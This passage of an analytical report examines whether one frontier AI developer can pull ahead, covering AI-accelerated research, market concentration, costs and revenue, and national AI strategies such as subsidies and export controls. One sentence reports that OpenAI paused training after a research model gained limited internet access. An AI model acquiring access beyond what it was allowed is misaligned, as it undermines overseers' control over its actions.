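Copying helps followers catch up with the leader, while capability feedback widens the lead. Korinek and Vipra point out that the feedback can keep widening the lead only if progress does not become harder too quickly.

That condition depends on two numbers. If each new model makes research s times as fast, and each improvement takes h times as much work as the one before, then each improvement takes h/s times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up only if s is larger than h. In the earlier example of two developers, s was 2 and h was 1, so each improvement took half as long as the one before. If s is 1.3 and h is 1.5, each improvement takes about 15% longer, and progress slows down despite the help from AI.

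When progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. A developer six months behind trails by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 2 if it doubles every six months. In the faster case, the developer would have to cut its lag to three months to bring the gap back to 1.4.

One real measure has been growing faster than that. It is how long a person would take to do the programming tasks that a model can complete half of the time. In July 2026, scaling01 put its doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a six-month lag means a 2.8-fold difference in task length, so when the follower's model can handle 10-hour tasks, the leader's can handle 28-hour ones.

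The lag in months grows only if AI helps the leader more than the follower. Suppose developer A's models make its research 50% faster, and B's weaker models make its research 30% faster. In a year, A makes progress that used to take 18 months, and B makes progress that used to take 15.6 months. B falls another 2.4 months behind, measured at the old pace, unless copying A saves it that much work. Public models and published papers could easily save B that much each year, but copying would save it much less if A kept its best models and methods secret.

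In April 2026, Epoch thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap with China may already have been widening because of such gains.

### Evidence from the leading developers

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that work took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 35% faster (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because the company can test ideas it would never have had the staff for.

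The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It also can't show that Anthropic is pulling away, because OpenAI and Google may be using their models in the same way. Anthropic also said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, Infobae reported in October. That figure is less informative because writing code is only part of research.

OpenAI's data come closer to measuring progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship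 between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

On this measure, six months of progress at the new speed is worth three and a half years at the old one. A rival that hadn't sped up would soon be too far behind to catch up. But OpenAI's record doesn't cover its rivals' unreleased models, and a breakthrough would lower the loss whether human researchers or AI made it. A model that gets better at predicting OpenAI's code also may not improve as much at other work.

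The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what the laboratories report.

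The forecast is also about when AI that can automate research will arrive, and several developers might build it within a few months of one another. If the date is right, though, the lags measured in 2026 will matter more. A follower six months behind could spend half a year competing with a developer that has automated its research, while still relying mostly on people for its own.

All this is good evidence that AI research has sped up at some leading companies, but weak evidence that one of them is leaving the others behind. The tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in November is evidence against that, at least for public models.

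### What slows down leaders and followers

Leading developers do not control everything they need. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic even though Google builds rival models. A chip supplier also has little reason to help one customer drive out the rest, since it would then have to bargain with a single powerful buyer. A leader could also lose much of its advantage overnight if someone stole its model's parameters, although the thief would still need chips to run the model for many customers.

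Some leaders have also slowed themselves down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly weakens the feedback. But smaller experiments continue during the delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

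Chinese followers face much stronger limits. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

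Less frequent releases would lengthen a follower's average lag even if each new model were no further behind on release day. Suppose each model is 5 months behind when it comes out. If the follower releases a model every 6 months, its lag grows to 11 months before the next one arrives and averages 8. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. Several developers releasing at different times would shorten these waits, but the chip rule affects all of China's developers at once.

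The limits on followers could still weaken. Chinese companies may smuggle chips, rent computing power without regulators noticing, or get better chips from domestic manufacturers. In April, Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but was much harder to predict after that. At the end of 2026, a pause sets an American leader back by days or weeks, while losing access to chips could set a Chinese follower back by months. A second-place American developer, by contrast, can buy the same chips as the leader and hire from the same pool of researchers.

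### How to tell whether one developer is pulling away

Settling the question would require an independent evaluator, such as CAISI or UK AISI, to test each developer's best internal model on the same day every few months, using private tasks that none of the models can yet complete. If the leader's advantage over the second-best developer kept growing through several rounds, and both had similar amounts of computing power, capability feedback would be the most likely cause. If the leader kept changing, copying and new ideas would be offsetting the effect of that feedback.

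A developer could measure the feedback by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others a model from six months earlier, with the same computing budget, and recording how long each team took to reach the same result. If the teams with the newest model finished only 5% sooner, a follower with six-month-old AI could make up the difference by copying, but probably not if they finished in half the time. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the advantage was growing. The hours needed for each comparable improvement would show how fast the research was getting harder.

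## How many frontier developers can the market pay for?

A developer that keeps up with the leader still has to pay for its next model, so rising costs can leave a market with only one or two firms even without a network effect. Figures Anthropic published in autumn 2026, before its planned stock-market listing, allow a rough estimate of how close frontier AI is to that point.

### What a developer pays for

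Research is the largest fixed cost, and most of it goes on work that customers never see. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with about 10% of that going on the final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Researchers' salaries are an additional cost.

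Adapting the model to a particular use, such as programming or customer service, adds a smaller fixed cost, while running costs rise with every question. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models and $2.7 billion on computing power to serve customers, who paid it about $4.5 billion.

By these figures, frontier AI is a natural monopoly, since one firm could serve the market more cheaply than several. Two developers, each with Anthropic's costs, would together spend $8.2 billion on training and $5.4 billion on serving customers, a total of $13.6 billion. One developer with a single, equally good model could serve the same customers for $9.5 billion, 30% less.

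That saving assumes the second developer's research only duplicates the first's. In practice, rivals try different methods, and one may find something the other would have missed. A monopolist could also raise its prices by more than it saved. Two developers can both make money in a natural monopoly, as long as customers spend enough to pay for the research twice.

### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

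A growing market should therefore make room for more developers, unless the cost of competing grows with it. The economist John Sutton explained when that cost grows in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, which compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. A salt producer's sunk cost is mainly the cost of a plant, which doesn't depend on how many people buy salt, so a larger country has room for more producers.

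Makers of breakfast cereals and frozen food can also win customers by advertising. Each percentage point of the market is worth more in a larger country, so every firm advertises more heavily there, and a few firms still dominate. Sutton called these advertising costs endogenous because rivalry among the firms determines how high they go. He applied the argument to research in a later book.

A simple contest, which is not Sutton's own model, shows how the argument works. Suppose several developers compete for a pool of 60 a year, which is what customers pay minus running costs. Each developer's share depends on its research spending, and one that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2.8 times as much. Three developers will then spend 20 each and just break even. If one cut its research spending to 10, its share would drop to 15% of the pool, or 9, and it would lose 1. If it raised its spending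 to 30, it would collect 28.7 and lose 1.3. If a fourth developer entered, all four would lose money.

If the pool grows to 600, each developer has ten times as much to gain from a better model, so each spends 200 on research instead of 20. There is still room for only three developers, rather than the 30 there would be if research still cost 20.

The limit on the number of developers depends on how strongly customers respond to research spending. If the ratio of two developers' earnings equals the ratio of their spending raised to a power g, and g is greater than 1, at most g / (g − 1) developers can break even.

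| g | Earnings of a developer that spends twice as much as its rival | Most developers that can break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.4 times the rival's | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 3 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 |

If g is 1 or less, extra spending wins too few customers to set off this escalation, and a bigger market does bring more firms.

Nobody has measured g for AI, but the leading developers act as if it were high. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Anthropic then committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on computing power from Amazon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose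 to its rivals if that plan fails. Mowshowitz also attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers preferring OpenAI's models.

### Revenue and costs up to late 2026

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether a frontier model's cost or its revenue would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue then grew much faster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing power and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter.

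Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million even though revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs far more than renting it years ahead, and had booked a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, or a little under 60 cents for each dollar of revenue.

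Anthropic's much larger net losses are a poor measure of how its business is performing. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was a non-cash loss from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites figures, obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times, showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Its revenue is growing about as fast. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), it roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to an annual rate of over $40 billion.

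Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't quite comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only the part it receives. But this difference is too small to explain their lead over the other specialised developers. Each of those, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, had revenue below $1 billion a year at its latest report in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye.

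### A back-of-envelope estimate

You and Bye cite an estimate that customers were paying for generative AI at a rate approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Some of that stays with companies that only build applications, so $200 billion overstates developers' revenue. Anthropic's 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter covered both research and serving customers, so serving customers alone cost less. After support staff and other expenses, about half of revenue, or $100 billion a year, might remain to pay fixed costs.

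About 60% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025 went on training. At the same share, training would cost OpenAI $30 billion of its $50 billion, and Anthropic about $24 billion, before salaries, of the nearly $40 billion a year it now spends. If staying at the frontier costs $30 billion a year, the pool can support three developers. Anthropic's results are roughly consistent with that cost. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year. Half of that is $34 billion, slightly more than the assumed fixed cost, and the company came close to breaking even.

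| Assumption | Left after running costs ($ billion a year) | Fixed cost of one developer ($ billion a year) | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, late 2026 | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Only 40% of revenue is left | 80 | 30 | 2 |
| Only 22% is left | 44 | 30 | 1 |
| Fixed cost is lower | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| After two years in which revenue and fixed cost both triple annually | 900 | 270 | 3 |
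| After two years in which revenue triples annually and fixed cost quadruples | 900 | 480 | 1 |
| After two years in which revenue doubles annually and fixed cost triples | 400 | 270 | 1 |
| After two years in which revenue triples annually and fixed cost doubles | 900 | 120 | 7 |
| After two years in which revenue grows 50% annually and fixed cost 20% | 225 | 43 | 5 |

The threefold and fourfold growth rates are from Epoch AI and cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's total spending on computing power. That total includes running costs, so the rates may overstate the growth in research spending. The 22% is the margin a single provider would earn, given how sensitive subscribers are to price. Revenue can't keep tripling for long either, because two more years of it would bring customers' spending to $1.8 trillion.

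The estimate also divides the market evenly, which probably overstates the third developer's sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $105 billion of the $200 billion. At these margins, a third company needs $60 billion in sales to cover its fixed cost, nearly two-thirds of the roughly $95 billion that everyone else earned combined. On sales alone, the market in late 2026 seems to pay for two frontier developers comfortably and a third only with difficulty.

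If Sutton's argument applies, the two rows with five and seven developers after two years are the least likely, because revenue and fixed cost rise together. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better AI. As long as additional research wins customers, developers will spend much of any increase in the pool trying to beat one another.

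The greatest danger for a follower is that revenue slows before spending does. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the company's prospectus put the commitments at $518 billion, most of which it could not cancel. A developer with such contracts can't cut its costs quickly if it stops gaining customers.

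Long contracts could also shrink the pool by starting a price war. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that the whole industry was short of computing power in spring 2026, and Kim (2026) described heavy users reaching their limits after a few prompts. A developer that can't serve any more customers has no reason to attract them with lower prices. But once it has spare computers that it must pay for under a long contract, renting them out at almost any price is better than leaving them idle. Some prices are already falling. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

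### Developers that spend less

A company slightly behind the frontier can survive on far less than $30 billion. Denain and Wu found that over 12 months in 2024 and 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research, and Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $216 million. At a 50% margin, Z.ai could cover that with $432 million in sales, about 0.2% of the 2026 market. Even if its costs had quadrupled since then, it would need less than 1% of the market, though salaries and other expenses would raise that figure. Z.ai's June 2026 model was about six months behind the best American one.

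If followers save money by learning from the leader, they should need fewer experiments, and final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. That share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with 10% at OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the comparison can't show how much followers save this way.

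Models below the frontier are in high demand, as the records from OpenRouter showed, but it is much harder to make money from them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. A model that is only good enough becomes a commodity, with many producers and low prices. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

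Followers that sell cheaper models can therefore raise the total number of developers while lowering the number at the frontier. Every customer who settles for a cheaper model leaves less money for frontier research. But if customers stop caring about small improvements, g also falls, and the leaders have less reason to outspend one another.

### Backers with other reasons to pay

Some developers don't need AI revenue to cover their costs. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could give its Llama models away because its main source of income was advertising, which free models did not undercut. Google can fund Gemini to protect its search engine, and a government may fund a domestic developer to avoid depending on foreign ones.

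These backers have far more money than the AI market provides. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the largest cloud and internet companies were on course for $770 billion in capital spending. That was nearly four times what customers were paying for generative AI, although some of the spending supports the companies' other businesses. Their money is also limited. Epoch AI projected that month that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter.

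Investors can also keep a developer going for years. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for almost five years of fixed costs at $30 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier developers' expansion. But Anthropic was growing very fast, and investors might be less patient with a developer in fourth place.

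xAI, which reached the frontier so quickly, also shows how a backer's plans can change. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since acquired it, and now rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including its rivals Anthropic and Google. A backer whose own model falls behind may earn more from its data centres by letting the leaders use them.

### Concentration among the suppliers

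Azoulay and colleagues expected the owners of such assets to gain control, even though the knowledge needed to build a model spreads easily. They point to industries from typesetting to disk drives, where a few firms often dominated despite rapid technical progress and falling prices. Google's search engine and Amazon's online store also grew from technology that competitors understood well.

OpenAI and Anthropic are only a partial exception. Both reached the frontier without owning a cloud business, but they pay companies that do. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, alongside a contract for computing power. Building enough capacity themselves would be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt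 data centre costs $38 billion up front, so all the money Anthropic had available in September would have paid for fewer than four.

The suppliers' markets are already concentrated. Three companies hold about 60% of cloud computing. Korinek and Vipra estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, although that figure leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that this memory makes up 63% of the chips' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. When developers earn more, suppliers with so few competitors can raise their prices, so a frontier model may become more expensive to develop without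 any additional research.

A follower can still find computers to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Price is a bigger problem, because lower prices require commitments lasting years, and a supplier will accept those only from a customer it expects to survive. A weaker developer may have to pay short-term prices for all of its computing power, when paying them for only part was enough to push Anthropic into a loss.

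Google is in a much better position. It designs its own chips and owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud and, by Parekh's account, about $161 billion to leasing systems built on Google's chips. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google can still earn some of the money as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder.

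## What a strong second position gives a country

Governments back domestic AI developers partly for profit and partly so that nobody abroad can switch off a technology they depend on. Economists showed in the 1980s that a subsidy can earn a country far more than it costs if the world market has room for only one firm, but earns very little if there is room for several.

### When a subsidy wins a market

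Economists call this argument strategic trade theory. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) uses it to explain why governments subsidise research and exports in industries with few competitors. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates it with an invented contest between Boeing and Airbus. Each company can build a 150-seat aircraft or stay out of the market, and all the buyers live in other countries.

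| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Both lose 5 | Boeing earns 100, Airbus nothing |
| Boeing stays out | Airbus earns 100, Boeing nothing | Neither earns anything |

Boeing has a head start and commits to building first. Airbus would lose 5 by following, so it stays out. Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would then earn 5 even with Boeing in the market. Boeing can see that Airbus will build and that it would lose money by building too, so Boeing stays out. Airbus earns 110, including 10 from taxpayers, and Europe gains 100 at America's expense.

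The subsidy can keep Boeing out only if it comes before Boeing commits to building. If Boeing has already committed, both companies build, Airbus earns 5 after the subsidy, and Europe as a whole loses 5. The leading AI developers have already committed. Anthropic, for example, could not easily get out of its long contracts for computing power, so a new European subsidy would hardly persuade it to leave the market.

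Krugman doubted that governments could use the theory well, because they would have to know the payoffs and predict how the rival would react. The favoured industry would also bid up the wages of scarce workers, such as software engineers, whom other industries need. Other countries might retaliate. Krugman's example was European telephone equipment, where each government bought from its own manufacturers and no manufacturer grew large enough to supply the whole continent cheaply. European governments that each pay for a national AI model could end up with the same problem.

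### The same subsidy in three kinds of AI market

Suppose the market supports two firms, so that Boeing and Airbus each earn 20 when both build. Airbus enters without help, and a subsidy of 10 can't keep Boeing out, so the subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to Airbus's owners. If the firms compete mainly on price, the subsidy can do harm, because Airbus cuts its price, Boeing responds, and both earn less. Krugman cites work by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman in which the best policy for such a market was a tax on exports. With four or five firms, most of the subsidy goes to foreign customers through lower prices.

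In a market that tips because users join the service other users are on, a government should spend its money early, on lowering prices. In the earlier model, two services have a network benefit of 12, A is 1 point better, and either can take the whole market. While users expect an even split, a price cut worth slightly more than 1 point brings them all to B. Once everyone has joined A, even the person who likes B most prefers A by 3 points, so B needs a cut three times as large. A government that acts late would do better to make A open its network to B's users.

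If the leader's capability compounds, the subsidy needed to keep B in business grows every year. In the earlier example without a network effect, B covers its fixed cost of 25 when it is 1 point behind. It falls 7 short at 4 points behind and 16 short at 7 points. At 10 points it has no customers and needs the full 25. A fixed annual subsidy therefore covers a shrinking share of the shortfall. The government has to pay enough for B to catch up with the leader, or spend the money on something else, such as a component that the leader needs.

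### The American and Chinese bets

The United States is betting on both lock-in and a compounding lead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems, in which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers chips, models, security and applications together. The order relied on existing federal lenders, such as the Export-Import Bank, and set no separate budget. Exporting widely makes sense if countries get tied to the platform they choose first, as Smith and Sacks argue. Washington has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which makes most sense if having more computing power now leads to a larger lead later.

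Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership leaves only a short and probably shrinking period in which to influence how AI spreads. Washington seems to be in a hurry, and by September 2026 it had gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains for minerals, chips and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The wording was broad enough to cover a joint project by American allies, though Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

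China's strategy puts more weight on using AI. In August 2025, its State Council set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China had set up a state-backed AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) that January. Total public spending is much harder to estimate. CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners* estimates $900 billion over a decade, but that figure also covers quantum technology and biotechnology.

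In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, Dean Ball, who worked on the American government's AI strategy, describes China's approach as building robots and other AI-driven machines, releasing open-weight models that closely follow the leaders, and using AI in factories now. The open-weight models support the other two parts, because a manufacturer that can't train a frontier model can put a free one in its robots. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures in the Brookings paper.

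In Krugman's matrix, giving models away makes the prize of 100 smaller for everybody. That hurts American developers, who need the prize to pay for their research, more than it hurts China if China earns its money from robots and cars. But Beijing doesn't fully control this policy, because Chinese companies chose open release for their own reasons and can stop. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that Alibaba kept the two latest models in its Qwen series closed.

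Ball thinks open-weight models are overrated as a source of national power and that habits, platforms and network effects are underrated. The evidence so far only partly supports this. American companies have better-known products, but customers have often changed their favourite model, and defaults have done more than network effects to keep them.

### Europe's gigafactories and South Korea's contest

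The European Union announced InvestAI in February 2025 to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", or very large AI computing centres. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. The EU and national governments offered up to €10 billion, roughly half of it from the EU, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion in private money. Brookings expects the first centres to open around mid-2028.

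The whole €30 billion is about $35 billion, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of one typical one-gigawatt data centre. Split among seven centres, it is too little to train models that compete with the leading American ones. The centres could still let European companies adapt and run open-weight models without renting foreign computers, which would be useful if those models stay close substitutes for the best ones. If the best models become much better and stay closed, Europe will have only weaker models to run on its computers.

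Saa-Requejo and a co-author recommend almost the opposite. They want Europe to adopt AI quickly instead of building it, and would offer large tax deductions for putting AI into production, drop the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover manufacturing and health care, and pool anonymised data from factories and hospitals. As a precedent for rules that make it easy to switch suppliers, they cite an EU payments law that made banks open their systems to newcomers. That law produced a competitive financial technology industry without anybody having to build new banks.

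South Korea is funding national champions but making them compete. In August 2025 the government chose five groups of companies for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project and planned to spend about 530 billion won ($390 million) on computing power, data and staff. It reviews the groups regularly and drops the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped a group led by the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

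The project's target was 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. On Epoch AI's scale, a model at 95% of the best score in April 2026 would have been about seven months behind. The budget is also a follower's budget, at little more than 1% of the $30 billion a year that staying at the frontier seems to cost. With that target and budget, South Korea has done well. Its science ministry says that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models. For all of 2025, the ministry counted 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean.

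Supporters of such programmes often cite Korean steel. Features and Targets describes how the World Bank advised South Korea in 1969 to make machinery instead of steel, because the country had no iron ore, little capital and a very efficient Japanese competitor next door. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. Its success is a good reason not to assume that a country can only do what it already does well. But POSCO could learn a mature technology and then keep using it for years, while a Korean AI developer has to catch up with models that improve every few months.

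### The case for adopting instead of building

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gives the strongest historical argument for adoption in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve over a long time and find uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that a country's rise depended more on how widely it spread such a technology across many industries than on whether it dominated a new industry early. A common theory attributes a country's rise to that early dominance and the profits it brings.

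In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and had many of the best chemists. The United States still became the leading economy, and Ding attributes much of this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread because American schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States trained more people in computing and used computers more widely. In both cases the decisive resource was a large pool of competent users, which a country can build without inventing the technology.

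RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly argues that Washington is preparing for a short race to artificial general intelligence when it faces a long one to spread the use of AI. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) adds that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and that AI will also need many complementary investments before it does the same.

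AI could differ from earlier technologies in two ways. It might help design better AI, which would let an early lead compound, whereas electric motors did not design better electric motors. Access to AI can also be cut off. A company that uses a model over the internet can lose it within hours, while a factory whose engineers had learned how to use interchangeable parts kept that knowledge.

Middle powers, meaning countries with strong economies and institutions but no frontier developers, have the most at stake in this argument. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) conclude that the race still open to these countries is to adapt frontier AI well to their economies and governments, though they don't think this will be easy. A summary from the Foundation for American Innovation, which published the paper with Carnegie, lists problems these countries must solve, including how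 to guarantee access to frontier AI and how to support citizens when income moves from wages at home to profits abroad.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht explains why a weak domestic model can be worse than none. A government that has spent a few hundred million on a national champion is embarrassed to admit failure, so it waits another year and pushes public offices to use the product. Leicht's example is French civil servants who struggle with a domestic video service for five minutes before giving up and phoning. Forcing a country's manufacturers to use second-rate AI in the same way would be far more expensive.

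### The June 2026 cut-off

A country that relies on imported AI can suddenly lose access to it, as became obvious in June 2026. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

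The US government soon reversed both decisions, and foreign users began to regain access to Anthropic's models on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The interruption was short, but it affected allies as well as rivals. According to Leicht, the government was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available. A country can't restore its access by negotiating when the dispute isn't about that country.

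IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November 2026, says that the American government asked laboratories to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. If such requests become common, Britain could lose the use of new models as well as early warning of what they can do.

Governments may restrict access again, for better reasons than they had in June. As models get better at breaking into computers, every developer and government has more reason to limit who can use them. Features and Targets notes that customers already get different speeds and usage limits, so a leading country's government could also gradually reduce another country's access without cutting it off.

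### The $500 billion alternative

In *The Moonshot*, a response to the cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimates that it would cost middle powers about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer of their own.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Payments to households and industries to keep political support | 80 |
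| Salaries and compensation for shares that recruits give up | 65 |
| Computing power to rent before the new centres open | 25 |
| Purchase of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents at the start | 3 |

Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, about four times what an established American developer seems to spend to stay at the frontier. It would cost more partly because it would buy its data centres outright and partly because it would start late. The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome to join. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, though these are order-of-magnitude guesses.

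The project would also need American chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things American companies need, above all ASML's chip-printing machines, if Washington blocks chip sales. This threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to argue the coalition's case in Washington. But the coalition could not use the same threat again to win access to American models.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, and still calls access deals and mutual dependence the best chance for a good outcome. Leicht argues that if frontier AI decides economic and military strength and America can't be relied on, a country that wants real sovereignty has to compete at the frontier. Leicht thinks the evidence for both conditions keeps growing.

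The essay argues most strongly against countries aiming to be a few months behind. If America locks its best models away, the essay argues, a follower can't copy them, and its own models won't be good enough for the tasks that matter. It also argues that if America keeps them available, buying them is cheaper than building worse ones.

That argument isn't convincing, because a government doesn't know which of the two it will face, and a follower can be worth having as insurance. Suppose a year without foreign AI would cost a country 100 if it had no model of its own and 40 if it had one six months behind, and that keeping such a model up to date costs 3 a year. The model would save 60 in a year-long cut-off, so it pays for itself if the chance of one in any year is above 5%. If cut-offs last only a month, as they might after a dispute like the one in June, the model saves 5, and the chance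 would have to be above 60%. The case for a national follower therefore depends on how long a cut-off might last as much as on how likely it is.

*Features and Targets* makes a similar case for keeping a sovereign model ready as a fallback while buying the best American models. Leicht also sees some value in a fallback and suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies might keep Mistral going for this purpose. Sharing the cost makes sense because ten countries that each maintained a spare model would together spend ten times as much and probably end up with worse models.

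### Specialising and pooling

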